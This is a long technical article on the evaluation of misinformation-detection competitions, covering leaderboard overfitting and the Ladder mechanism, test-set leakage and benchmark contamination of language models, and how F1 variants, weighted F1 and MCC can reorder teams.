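Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits many files of random answers, keeps those that score better than 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each post. Each kept file agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. They simulated this with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. On 4,000 posts, a random file that beats 50% gets about 50.6% right on average.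 By the usual normal approximation, a vote based on 1,000 submissions would get about 61% of those posts right, but still only half of the other 8,000. With CONSTRAINT's 2,140 posts and limit of five submissions, the same attack would reach about 51%, so the limit was ample protection against it.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, limits what the leaderboard shows. It works as follows:

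1. The leaderboard stores the team's best score so far.
2. If a new submission beats the stored score by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and stores it.
3. Otherwise it shows the old score again.

If the margin is one point and the stored score is 90%, a submission scoring 90.6% shows up as 90%, and one scoring 92% shows up as 92%. Changing one answer out of 2,140 moves the real score by about 0.05 points, so a team testing one post at a time will nearly always see no change.

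The protection works because the displayed score can seldom change. With a margin of one point, it can rise at most about 100 times, however many files the team sends. Blum and Hardt prove that for k submissions and n test posts, the error in the displayed best score grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the random-answer attack can make the error grow like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by 10, but (log k / n)^(1/3) by only about 1.26.

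The margin is hard to choose in advance, so they also give a version that sets it from the data. For plain accuracy, if the new file and the stored one differ in correctness on d posts, the improvement shows only if the net gain is more than roughly √d posts. A file that fixes 25 old mistakes and makes 15 new ones has d = 40 and a net gain of 10. Since √40 is about 6.3, the improvement shows. With 22 fixes and 18 new mistakes, the net gain of 4 would be too small.

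One drawback is that honest teams do not hear about small real improvements. Another is that a participant may open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyzes this case and finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The CONSTRAINT winner shows little sign of having gained from feedback. Glazkova and colleagues' five submissions scored between 98.18% and 98.69%, and the best has the number 2 in its file name. If the numbers follow the order of submission, the three later files all did worse, whereas a team learning the labels from feedback would be expected to improve. Counting only the best of five submissions still raises a team's score somewhat by chance.

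### Training on the test posts

The team that came third at CONSTRAINT, Li, Xia and colleagues (2021), used the test set in another way. *Exploring Text-transformers in AAAI 2021 Shared Task* describes pseudo-labelling, in which a trained model predicts labels for unlabelled posts, and the team adds the most confident predictions to the training set as if they were correct and then trains again. Under their rule, "a test data" predicted with a probability above 0.95 goes into the training set. If they applied this rule as written, their final system was trained on posts from the test set.

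The system did not train on the test posts' gold labels, and the CONSTRAINT call has no rule against using the posts without them. Because the labels stayed hidden, this is a much weaker leak than probing. But the score now estimates how well the system does on a batch of posts that it can study before making its final predictions. A platform could work this way if it retrained on each day's posts, but not if it had to judge each post as soon as it appeared.

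Training on a model's confident predictions for the test posts could help because those posts contain names, phrases and rumours that are missing from the training set. A confident prediction about one post on a new rumour may help the next model classify a less obvious post on the same subject. If that prediction is wrong, though, the next model is likely to repeat the mistake.

The reported gain is from 0.981 to 0.985, or about nine posts out of 2,140, and the two scores may not be comparable. The paper identifies the 0.985 as a test score but gives the 0.981 while discussing cross-validation, in which a team splits its labelled data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the rest. If the 0.981 came from cross-validation, the difference could just mean that the test posts were slightly easier. Comparing both versions of the model on a third set of posts that neither had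 seen would show the effect of pseudo-labelling more clearly.

Extra training data from the web can reveal the labels of test posts as well as their text when organisers copied those labels from public fact-checks. Some of NoFake's extra training material at CheckThat! 2021, for example, may have covered the test articles. The same kind of material did not help at CONSTRAINT, where Glazkova and colleagues added headlines from FakeCovid and CoAID, another collection of COVID-19 misinformation, to the training data for one of their five submissions. That submission scored the lowest of the five.

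### Near-duplicate posts

If a test post has a copy in the training set, a system can classify it correctly by memorizing the copy. This can happen without any misconduct, because people copy each other's posts, bots repeat them, and a random split then puts some copies in each set. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake news collection unrelated to COVID-19, found that without removing duplicates before the split, 19.37% of the test documents also appeared word for word in the training set.

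In *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked for duplicates in 20 social media datasets and found some in 18. To measure the effect, they left each test set unchanged and removed every training post that had a copy in it. They then did the same for near-copies, using a cut-off of 20 single-character edits.

| Dataset | F1, all training posts | F1, without duplicates | F1, without near-duplicates |
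|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 16 (rumours) | 62.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 |
| Twitter 15 (rumours) | 60.4 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| COVID-19 vaccine stance | 80.7 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| HatEval'19 (hate speech) | 78.2 | 80.4 | 80.2 |

The drop in scores varies widely. Twitter 16 has only 818 tweets, so even a few copies matter, and part of its drop may come from the smaller training set. For COVID-19 vaccine stance, the drop is under two points. That would hardly matter for deciding whether a method works at all, but it is far more than the 0.14 points between first and fifth place at CONSTRAINT.

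Mu and colleagues also report that removing duplicates changed the ranking of models in 17 of 19 datasets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models were five snapshots from the end of one training run, often with scores within a point of each other, and any retraining could reorder them. The order changed even in P-Stance, where 99.9% of the posts are distinct.

WNUT's organisers removed similar tweets before sampling any for labelling. For CONSTRAINT, the overview by Patwa and colleagues gives no count of duplicates, but there is good reason to suspect near-copies among the real posts. One real post reports the number of testing laboratories in India and the tests done "as on 25th August 2020". Health agencies repeatedly issue bulletins like this with only the figures changed, so one day's bulletin could easily have landed in the training set and the next day's in the test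 set. Other researchers did remove duplicates at the time. *Mega-COV* (2020), for example, removed them from CoAID and ReCOVery, a collection of COVID-19 news articles, before training on them.

### Reuse after the labels are published

A test set usually stays hidden only until the competition ends. The CONSTRAINT organisers use their data repository, *covid19 fake news detection*, to offer the test posts and labels to anyone who applies to join the competition on CodaLab. The Hindi task's post-test phase has no end date and was still running in November 2026.

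Publishing the labelled test set lets other researchers reproduce the results and find labelling mistakes, but it also removes every limit on how often a team can check its score. A researcher may try fifty variants on the test set and publish the best, and the next researcher may start from that variant and try fifty more. Later papers may therefore report higher scores on the same 2,140 posts without the protection that the original entries had. After the competition, one team beat the winning score by adding rules about user names and link domains. Later test scores are not the same kind of evidence as those from December 2020.

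In practice, this may do less harm than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt examined a competition on Kaggle, a commercial contest site, in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. The site had divided 12,000 test items into a public part of 3,600, whose scores teams saw during the contest, and a private part of 8,400 for the final ranking. After 1,785 valid submissions, the leading entries generally scored slightly worse on the public part than on the private part, whereas fitting the systems to the public part should have had the opposite effect. Blum and Hardt attributed the difference to chance variation in how many hard items each part contained.

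They also suggest an explanation. People who use a test set only to check whether a new system is well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder rule on their own. The leading entries also tended to fail on the same items, so hundreds of submissions were not hundreds of independent guesses at the labels. This may well be true of CONSTRAINT too, where many of the top systems were closely related to BERT.

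Still, this is a single competition with a fairly large test set and a limit on how often teams could submit. It offers some reassurance about ordinary reuse of a test set by people trying to build better systems, but not about duplicates, which inflate a score even the first time anyone computes it.

### Language models that have read the test

Google trained BERT before the pandemic, so its training data could not have included CONSTRAINT's labels. Newer large language models are trained on huge collections of web text, which may include old test sets, papers that quote them and the fact-checks behind their labels. For instance, Hugging Face's *Constraint@AAAI2021* page hosts an open copy of the CONSTRAINT data. Researchers call the presence of test data in training data benchmark contamination. Outsiders can rarely check for it directly, because many developers do not disclose their training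 data.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, therefore contaminated models on purpose. They continued pre-training models of different sizes on various texts, then tested them on LIAR2, a set of about 23,000 short political statements with six truth ratings. Random guessing gets about 16.7%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted in training.

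| Text added to the training data | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 24.4 | 29.2 |
| Papers on fake news detection, general news | 28.8 | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| Papers about LIAR2 or its predecessor | 29.2 | 29.8 | 33.5 |
| LIAR2 statements without labels | 31.1 | 32.2 | 34.5 |
| LIAR2 statements with labels | 32.5 | 45.7 | 51.3 |

Training on the statements with their labels, rather than on the statements alone, raised the smallest model's score by about one point and the largest model's by about 17. Larger models evidently memorize more of their training data, so contamination can exaggerate the advantage of size. The largest model still got almost half of the statements wrong after training on the answers, so finding a test set in a model's training data does not mean that the model can reproduce it.

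The same paper proposes a formula for correcting contaminated scores, but the results are hard to accept as estimates of real ability. On a two-class test of film reviews, the formula lowers the 7B model's accuracy from 94.6% to 30.7%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Xu and colleagues caution that the adjusted figure does not accurately show how the model would perform without contamination.

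Even if a fact-checking model has never seen the test set, it may know the answers from news reports. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tests for this by masking details in claims that might trigger a memory and asking the model again whether each claim is true. Accuracy fell by only 0.032, but this hid a drop of 0.291, because 68% of the claims were false and opposite changes in recall for true and false claims almost cancelled out. Masking also makes claims harder to judge, so the paper repeats the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. The comparison suggests that most of the drop came from lost access to remembered outcomes.

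A model from 2026 has had years of debunked COVID-19 rumours to learn from, which the teams of 2020 lacked. Using knowledge from past news is legitimate, and it helps with rumours that keep coming back. But a high score for such a model on CONSTRAINT would be poor evidence that it could spot false claims in the first weeks of a new epidemic.

Attempts to measure the effect by comparing scores on older and newer claims have given conflicting results. In *RealFactBench* (2025), the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 70.07% on material from before 2024 to 48.74% on later material. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), the same model scored 80.45% on claims made after its training cut-off and 72.57% on earlier ones. One group of claims may be easier than the other, and a recent claim can be about an old event. The comparison with GPT-2-XL is more convincing because both models judged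 the same claims.

Organisers have two main defences. One is never to publish the test labels. The labels for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, were never published, and *WinoWhat* (2025) cites evidence that large training collections probably do not contain its test set. One such collection contained 58.2% of the items in an older test of the same type. However, withholding the labels means that somebody has to keep a scoring service running for years, and outsiders cannot check the labels for errors.

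The other defence is to use new material. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025, after the model's training cut-off. The model got 74.5% right when asked directly, and 83.9% when several copies of it debated. A set like this does not stay new for long, so *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed for monthly updates. The first edition has 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. A language model wrote the claims, and people checked them against the evidence.

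LiveFact also tests whether a model is relying on memory, by replacing real names in the claims and evidence with invented ones ("Trump" becomes "Wannetta") and running the test again. The memory score is the fall in accuracy multiplied by the share of verdicts that changed, times 100. If accuracy drops by five points and 20% of the verdicts change, the score is 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1. A model that relies only on the supplied evidence should score close to zero. Because the claims change with each monthly edition, a higher benchmark score in a later month may mean a better model or just easier claims.

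## How F1 is computed and how the choice of average changes a ranking

Organisers have to reduce each team's thousands of right and wrong answers to one score. The usual measures can rank the same teams differently, and some give a high score to a program that never flags anything.

### From four counts to one score

WNUT's organisers scored only the "informative" class, which made up 944 of the 2,000 test tweets. Nguyen and colleagues give the precision and recall of NutCracker, one of the two joint winners, and the four counts behind them follow by arithmetic:

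| | Gold label: informative | Gold label: uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted informative | 855 true positives (TP) | 81 false positives (FP) |
| Predicted uninformative | 89 false negatives (FN) | 975 true negatives (TN) |

Researchers call such a table a confusion matrix. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), here 855/936 or 0.9135. Recall is TP / (TP + FN), here 855/944 or 0.9057. F1 is their harmonic mean:

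F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For NutCracker this is 1,710/1,880, or 0.9096.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average is. A program that labels every WNUT tweet "informative" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.472. The ordinary average would be 0.736, but F1 is 0.641. That is still higher than the scores of the last two teams in the ranking, 0.5800 and 0.5789.

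The formula does not include true negatives, so NutCracker got no direct credit for the 975 tweets it correctly labelled "uninformative". F1 therefore depends on which class is scored, and the same predictions have an F1 of 0.9198 when that class is "uninformative".

False positives and false negatives enter the formula only as a sum. Two systems can therefore make quite different mistakes and get the same F1. Four pairs of teams at WNUT tied on F1 with different precision and recall, including these two:

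| Team | Precision | Recall | False positives | False negatives | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutCracker | 0.9135 | 0.9057 | 81 | 89 | 0.9096 | 0.9150 |
| NLP_North | 0.9029 | 0.9163 | 93 | 79 | 0.9096 | 0.9140 |
| Linguist Geeks | 0.9130 | 0.8337 | 75 | 157 | 0.8715 | 0.8840 |
| DSC-IITISM | 0.8343 | 0.9121 | 171 | 83 | 0.8715 | 0.8730 |

Linguist Geeks missed 157 reports of cases, deaths or tests, while DSC-IITISM missed only 83 but raised 96 more false alarms. DSC-IITISM therefore made 22 more mistakes in total, but its F1 is no lower because it found 74 more informative tweets. Someone running a case-tracking dashboard would probably have a clear preference, depending on whether a person checks the flagged tweets.

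### Averages over classes

When organisers care about every class, they compute an F1 for each and combine them. NutCracker's two values are 0.9096 for "informative" and 0.9198 for "uninformative", and there are three common ways to combine them:

- Macro F1 is the plain average, 0.9147.
- Weighted F1 multiplies each value by the class's share of the test items: 0.472 × 0.9096 + 0.528 × 0.9198 = 0.9150.
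- Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes and applies the F1 formula once to the totals. The result is also 0.9150.

Micro F1 equals accuracy when each item has one gold label and one predicted label. Each mistake then counts as a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the gold class. With C correct answers and E mistakes, there are C true positives, E false positives and E false negatives, so micro F1 is 2C / (2C + 2E), or C / (C + E). The two measures can differ when a post can have several labels, as in the second part of CONSTRAINT's Hindi task.

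"Macro F1" has two meanings. Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that some papers average the F1 scores of the classes, as above, while others average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. They prove that the second method never gives a lower score than the first and can give one up to 0.5 higher.

One of their examples has 100 items of class A and 10,100 of class B. The classifier labels everything A except for 100 of the B items, so it is wrong on 98% of the items. Recall is 1 and precision is about 0.01 for class A, and these values are swapped for class B. Both classes have an F1 of about 0.02, so the average of the F1 scores is also about 0.02. But precision and recall each average about 0.505, so the averages-first score is about 0.505.

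In a less contrived case, where 95% of the items belong to one class and a program guesses at random, the average of the F1 scores is about 0.37 and the averages-first version is about 0.50. Opitz and Burst show that the two versions can also rank two classifiers in opposite orders. They recommend the average of the F1 scores, and ask researchers to at least say which version they used. A later survey, *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024), quotes a team that had tuned its system to one version without knowing that the organisers scored with the other.

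### Why weighted F1 was almost the same as accuracy at CONSTRAINT

Weighted F1 equals accuracy when a system predicts each class exactly as often as it occurs, whatever the sizes of the classes. Suppose a class has n of the N test items, and the system predicts it b times, c of them correctly. The F1 for that class is 2c / (n + b), which is c/n when b equals n. Weighting by the class's share of the test set, n/N, gives c/N. The sum of c/N over all classes is the share of items the system got right, which is its accuracy.

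Weighted F1 and accuracy were bound to be nearly equal for a good system at CONSTRAINT. The winner made 28 mistakes on the 1,120 real and 1,020 fake posts, and even if all 28 had been on posts of one class, the two scores would have differed by only about 0.001 of a percentage point. The scores stay close for much weaker systems too. Patwa and colleagues report an accuracy of 85.37% and a weighted F1 of 85.39% for a decision tree, one of their baselines. In the ranking, only the official baseline shows a visible gap, with an accuracy of 93.32% and an F1 of 93.42%. That looks like a misprint, because Patwa and colleagues give its F1 as 93.32% elsewhere in the same overview.

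Macro F1 would also have been nearly the same, because the two classes are almost equal in size. The choice of average therefore hardly mattered at CONSTRAINT, and the ranking effectively orders systems by how many posts they classified correctly. The measures differ substantially only for a system that heavily favors one class. For example, always answering "real" gives an accuracy of 52.3% but a weighted F1 of 36.0%.

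Opitz could not find a clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, and points out that an additional mistake can raise weighted F1. For example, a program that labels all 100 posts A in a test set with 50 posts of class A and 50 of class B has a weighted F1 of 0.333. If the test set gains ten more posts of class A and the program gets all ten wrong, accuracy falls from 50% to 45%, but weighted F1 rises to 0.341, because class A has the higher F1 and now has more weight. This cannot distort a ranking of teams tested on the same posts, since correcting a mistake on a fixed test set always raises weighted F1, but it is a reason not to compare weighted F1 across test sets.

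### What a fixed answer scored at NLP4IF

When one class is much more common than the other, weighted F1 can be high for a program that has learned nothing. Suppose a program always predicts a class with share p. Its recall for that class is 1 and its precision is p, so the F1 is 2p / (1 + p). The F1 for everything else is 0. Multiplying by the class's weight, p, gives

weighted F1 = 2p² / (1 + p)

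If a classifier assigns every example in a two-class test set to the majority class, its weighted F1 is 2p² / (1 + p), where p is that class's share of the examples. This is 0.33 when the classes are equal in size, 0.64 when p = 0.75 and 0.93 when p = 0.95. The same classifier's macro F1 is p / (1 + p), which never exceeds 0.5.

NLP4IF ranked teams by the mean of their weighted F1 scores on the seven questions. The table gives the English results from Shaar and colleagues, starting with the question on false information.

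| Team | Q2 false | Q1 claim | Q3 public interest | Q4 harm | Q5 fact-check | Q6 harm to society | Q7 government | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOKOFOU | 0.913 | 0.835 | 0.978 | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.908 | 0.889 | 0.897 |
| dunder_mifflin | 0.923 | 0.807 | 0.966 | 0.868 | 0.852 | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.891 |
| NARNIA | 0.925 | 0.831 | 0.976 | 0.822 | 0.854 | 0.909 | 0.849 | 0.881 |
| InfoMiner | 0.886 | 0.819 | 0.946 | 0.841 | 0.803 | 0.884 | 0.867 | 0.864 |
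| advex | 0.927 | 0.784 | 0.987 | 0.858 | 0.703 | 0.878 | 0.866 | 0.858 |
| Lang Research Lab NC | 0.873 | 0.842 | 0.914 | 0.829 | 0.792 | 0.894 | 0.849 | 0.856 |
| Majority baseline (fixed answers) | 0.927 | 0.612 | 1.000 | 0.770 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.821 | 0.830 |
| HunterSpeechLab | 0.822 | 0.738 | 0.824 | 0.744 | 0.426 | 0.878 | 0.720 | 0.736 |
| spotlight | 0.822 | 0.813 | 0.217 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.905 | 0.877 | 0.729 |

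The question closest to misinformation detection was whether a tweet appears to contain false information. The baseline scored 0.927 on it, and no team did better. advex equalled the baseline, and TOKOFOU, the overall winner, scored 0.913. Solving 2p² / (1 + p) = 0.927 gives p ≈ 0.95, so about 95% of the tweets had the same answer, presumably "no". The baseline's macro F1 would have been only about 0.49.

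The organisers may not have scored this question on all 418 test tweets, because no whole number out of 418 gives exactly 0.927. A count of 289 out of 304 does, and the baseline also answered the first question correctly for 304 tweets. Perhaps the organisers scored the false-information question only on tweets that contained a verifiable claim. If they did the same for public interest, the baseline's perfect score there also covers fewer than 418 tweets.

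A system can score below the baseline and still find false tweets. For example, in a set of 1,000 tweets, 50 of them false, one program might flag nothing while another flags 100 tweets, including 30 of the 50 false ones.

| Measure | Never flags | Flags 100, catches 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (micro F1) | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.926 | 0.924 |
| Macro F1 | 0.487 | 0.676 |
| F1 for "false" | 0 | 0.400 |

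The program that catches 60% of the false tweets scores lower on accuracy and slightly lower on weighted F1, but much higher on the other two measures. TOKOFOU's system may have been similar, but the published scores are not enough to tell, because a weighted F1 of 0.913 also fits a system that caught almost none of the false tweets and raised some false alarms.

The results for Arabic and Bulgarian are slightly better on this question:

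| Team | Arabic mean | Arabic Q2 | Arabic Q7 | Bulgarian mean | Bulgarian Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R00 | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.663 | – | – |
| iCompass (late entry) | 0.748 | 0.746 | 0.585 | – | – |
| HunterSpeechLab | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.690 | 0.817 | 0.943 |
| advex | 0.728 | 0.821 | 0.205 | 0.837 | 0.955 |
| InfoMiner | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.588 | 0.578 | 0.749 |
| DamascusTeam | 0.664 | 0.754 | 0.589 | – | – |
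| Majority baseline | 0.663 | 0.786 | 0.579 | 0.792 | 0.951 |
| spotlight | 0.661 | 0.703 | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.926 |

advex beat the baseline on false information in both languages, by 0.035 in Arabic and 0.004 in Bulgarian. No other team did so in either language, and that includes R00, the Arabic winner.

Averaging over seven questions also affected the ranking. advex came third in Arabic largely because it scored 0.205 on the question of whether a tweet needs the government's attention. If the team had given the baseline's fixed answer to that question, its mean would have been 0.781, level with R00.

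The Arabic baseline is also weaker than it could have been. Its score of 0.152 on the first question means its fixed answer was correct for only about 32% of the test tweets, so the organisers probably chose the most common answer in the training data. The opposite answer to that question would have raised the baseline's mean to about 0.72, above three of the six ranked teams.

### The Fake News Challenge under two measures

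The scoring rule in the first Fake News Challenge, in 2017, favoured the most common classes. Fifty teams built systems to classify whether a news article agreed with a headline, disagreed with it, discussed the same topic without taking a position, or was unrelated. In *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*, Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018) reran and rescored the top three systems.

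The official score gave 0.25 points for correctly classifying a pair as related or unrelated, and another 0.75 points for giving a related pair the exact label. The organisers wanted to reduce the influence of the unrelated pairs, which were by far the most common. They did not correct for the imbalance among the related pairs, most of which were labelled "discuss".

The class counts in Riedel, Augenstein and colleagues (2017), *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge*, allow anyone to check the effect. The test set had 18,349 unrelated pairs and 7,064 related ones, of which 4,464 were "discuss", 1,903 "agree" and 697 "disagree". A perfect system would get 18,349 × 0.25 + 7,064 = 11,651.25 points. Now take a system that separates related from unrelated pairs perfectly and then answers "discuss" for every related pair:

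- The unrelated pairs earn 18,349 × 0.25 = 4,587.25 points.
- The related pairs earn 7,064 × 0.25 = 1,766 points for being recognised as related.
- The "discuss" pairs earn another 4,464 × 0.75 = 3,348 points.

The total is 9,701.25 points, or 0.833 of the maximum, compared with 0.820 for the winner. This hypothetical system scores higher without identifying any article that agrees or disagrees with its headline, although the task was meant to find such articles.

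Hanselowski and colleagues proposed macro F1 instead. The imaginary system has an F1 of 1 for "unrelated", 0.774 for "discuss" and 0 for the other two classes, so its macro F1 is 0.444. The order of the top three also changes:

| System | Official score | Macro F1 | F1 agree | F1 disagree | F1 discuss | F1 unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos (1st) | 0.820 | 0.582 | 0.539 | 0.035 | 0.760 | 0.994 |
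| Athene (2nd) | 0.820 | 0.604 | 0.487 | 0.151 | 0.780 | 0.996 |
| UCLMR (3rd) | 0.817 | 0.583 | 0.479 | 0.114 | 0.747 | 0.989 |
| One half of the Talos system | 0.830 | 0.570 | 0.520 | 0.003 | 0.762 | 0.994 |
| Always "discuss" if related | 0.833 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.774 | 1 |
| Human raters | 0.859 | 0.754 | 0.588 | 0.667 | 0.765 | 0.997 |

Athene moves from second place to first, and Talos from first to third, although the gap of 0.001 between UCLMR and Talos is too small to mean much. Talos averaged two models, and the tree-based one alone would have scored higher than the full system under the official rule, even though it almost never identified a disagreeing article.

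Hanselowski and some of the co-authors built Athene, so the measure they propose puts their own entry first. The case against the official score does not depend on that, because the 0.833 follows from the class counts alone. That figure is a little unfair to the teams, however, because it assumes perfect separation of related from unrelated pairs, which no real system achieved. According to UCLMR's published confusion matrix, if the team had kept its own decisions about which pairs were related and answered "discuss" for all of those, it would have scored 79.69%, the same as the team in sixth place, instead of 81.72%.

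The human results also support using macro F1. Five people labelled 200 pairs, and their combined answers scored 0.859 by the official rule, only 0.026 more than always answering "discuss". By macro F1 the gap is 0.310. The human figure for "disagree" is rough, though, because only about 2% of the pairs in the whole dataset have that label, so a typical sample of 200 would contain about four. The raters also agreed poorly on the three related classes, with a kappa of 0.218, so some of the systems' mistakes may be matters of opinion.

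The challenge's score was unusual, but standard measures can also rank systems differently. Opitz rescored 37 systems from a 2017 contest on whether tweets were positive, negative or neutral. The organisers had ranked them by macro recall, the plain average of the recall for each class, and named two joint winners. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Its recall also varied much less across the classes, from 64.0% to 69.8%, compared with 51.4% to 87.8% for one of the winners. Someone who did not know which kind of tweet would be common might reasonably choose the fifth-placed system.

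### The Matthews correlation coefficient

MediaEval ranked its conspiracy-theory systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For two classes the formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, and its value is the same whichever class is called positive. For the program above that flagged 100 tweets and caught 30, TP is 30, FP is 70, FN is 20 and TN is 880. The numerator is 26,400 − 1,400 = 25,000, the denominator is about 65,380, and MCC is 0.38. For the program that never flags anything, the formula gives 0/0, which software usually reports as 0. MCC therefore ranks the two programs in the same order as macro F1, and the score of 0 makes it clear that the second program is useless.

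At WNUT, Linguist Geeks and DSC-IITISM tied on an F1 of 0.8715, but MCC would have separated them, giving Linguist Geeks 0.769 and DSC-IITISM 0.749. Linguist Geeks has the higher MCC because it correctly classified more uninformative tweets. NutCracker's MCC is 0.829 and its F1 is 0.910, so a good system's MCC may look mediocre beside F1 scores from other competitions.

The version of MCC for several classes has the same numerator as kappa, accuracy minus the agreement expected by chance, but a different denominator. Subtracting chance agreement is useful for data like MediaEval's, where one class dominates. *TIB's Visual Analytics Group at MediaEval '20* describes the 2020 development set, in which 4,173 of 5,999 tweets were unrelated to any conspiracy theory. A program that labelled every tweet as unrelated would have an accuracy of 70% and an MCC of 0.

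*Classifying Text-Based Conspiracy Tweets related to COVID-19 using Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2023) shows how far F1 and MCC can diverge on real data. On the team's own test split, one version of its system had an average F1 of 0.877, which looks good by itself, but an average MCC of only 0.158. On the organisers' test data, its MCC was 0.056, barely better than guessing. The paper suggests that the models failed because few tweets promoted or discussed each theory.

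In MediaEval 2022, systems gave each tweet a probability of promoting a conspiracy theory, and the organisers computed MCC at whichever cut-off produced the highest score. Teams therefore avoided any penalty for choosing a bad cut-off, but a real user has to choose one without knowing the correct labels. The published score is an upper limit on the MCC that the same probabilities could have achieved on those tweets.

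### What each measure assumes about the cost of errors

The most direct way to compare two systems is to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. In the example with 1,000 tweets, the program that never flags anything misses 50 false tweets, while the other program misses 20 and wrongly flags 70. The second program avoids 30 misses but adds 70 false alarms, so it is the better choice if one miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as one false alarm. This might well be true if a fact-checker reads the flagged tweets, and false if a platform deletes them automatically.

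*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues for judging measures by how well they reflect the trade-off between false positives and false negatives in an actual decision. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that accuracy corresponds to the strong assumption that both mistakes are equally harmful. In medicine, however, missing a disease is often much worse than giving an unnecessary treatment.

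F1 for one class implicitly sets a trade-off between true positives and false positives. Two systems have the same F1, say F, if one has (2 − F) / F extra false positives for each extra true positive. At WNUT, with F = 0.8715, the rate is 1.3, which is why DSC-IITISM's 74 extra true positives exactly offset its 96 extra false positives. At an F1 of 0.4 the rate is 4, and at 0.2 it is 9. The rate depends on how good the system already is, not on how much harm a mistake causes. In a hard task, where F1 is low, a team that wants to raise it should flag posts quite freely.

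Macro recall gives more weight to errors on rarer classes. With 50 false tweets and 950 others, missing one false tweet lowers the score 19 times as much as one false alarm. Unlike macro F1, macro recall does not change merely because the class proportions do, which matters when a system moves from a test set to a real platform.

| Measure | Price of errors | Case for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
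| Accuracy, micro F1 | Every mistake costs the same | Easy to understand; fine for balanced classes | High for a fixed answer when one class dominates |
| Weighted F1 | Almost the same as accuracy | Some penalty for lopsided predictions | Same problem as accuracy, and harder to interpret |
| F1 for one class | Varies with the score | Suits a search for one kind of post | No credit for true negatives |
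| Macro F1 | Mistakes involving rare classes cost more | Each class counts equally | Two formulas; depends on class shares |
| Macro recall | Inversely proportional to class size | Unaffected by class shares | Can hide a flood of false alarms |
| MCC | No fixed price | Uses all four counts; 0 for a fixed answer | Hard to translate into costs |

Researchers still choose among these measures inconsistently. *Are Prompts All You Need?* (2025), which classifies software requirements, uses macro F1 because its classes are imbalanced and the most common one can dominate weighted F1. *Wine Quality Prediction with Ensemble Trees* (2025) gives class imbalance as its reason for using weighted F1. The choice depends on whether a mistake on a rare class should count for more than a mistake on a common one, which class imbalance alone does not determine. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*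 (2025) therefore treats error costs and class balance as two separate decisions. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a general guide, recommends F1 for imbalanced data where both precision and recall matter, and describes MCC as the more balanced summary.

Language models sometimes decline to answer, so evaluators must also decide how to score those cases. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) reports accuracy and macro F1, and counts answers such as "cannot determine" as wrong. Under this rule, a model that answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 81 right has an accuracy of 81%, although 90% of the answers it gave were right. This is reasonable if every video needs a verdict, but it penalises useful caution if a person can take over the unclear cases.

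Opitz read 42 overview papers from recent competitions and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their measure and only about one in ten gave a sensible argument for it. The overviews of the COVID-19 tasks WNUT, CONSTRAINT and NLP4IF all name their measure, but none explains why it suits the task. Opitz recommends publishing more than one measure, and naming several winners when there is no strong case for just one. WNUT's table partly meets this standard, since its precision and recall figures are enough to reconstruct every team's confusion matrix. NLP4IF published only weighted F1 for each question, so readers cannot calculate from its tables how many false tweets the winning system found.

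## When a difference between two scores is only chance

Weighted F1 was almost the same as accuracy at CONSTRAINT, so each team's score is effectively a count of its errors on the 2,140 test posts. The table converts the top ten scores in Patwa and colleagues' results into error counts.

| Place | Team | Weighted F1 (%) | Errors | Errors more than the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g2tmn | 98.69 | 28 | – |
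| 2 | saradhix | 98.65 | 29 | 1 |
| 3 | xiangyangli | 98.60 | 30 | 2 |
| 4 | Ferryman | 98.55 | 31 | 3 |
| 5 | gundapusunil | 98.55 | 31 | 3 |
| 6 | DarrenPeng | 98.46 | 33 | 5 |
| 7 | maxaforest | 98.46 | 33 | 5 |
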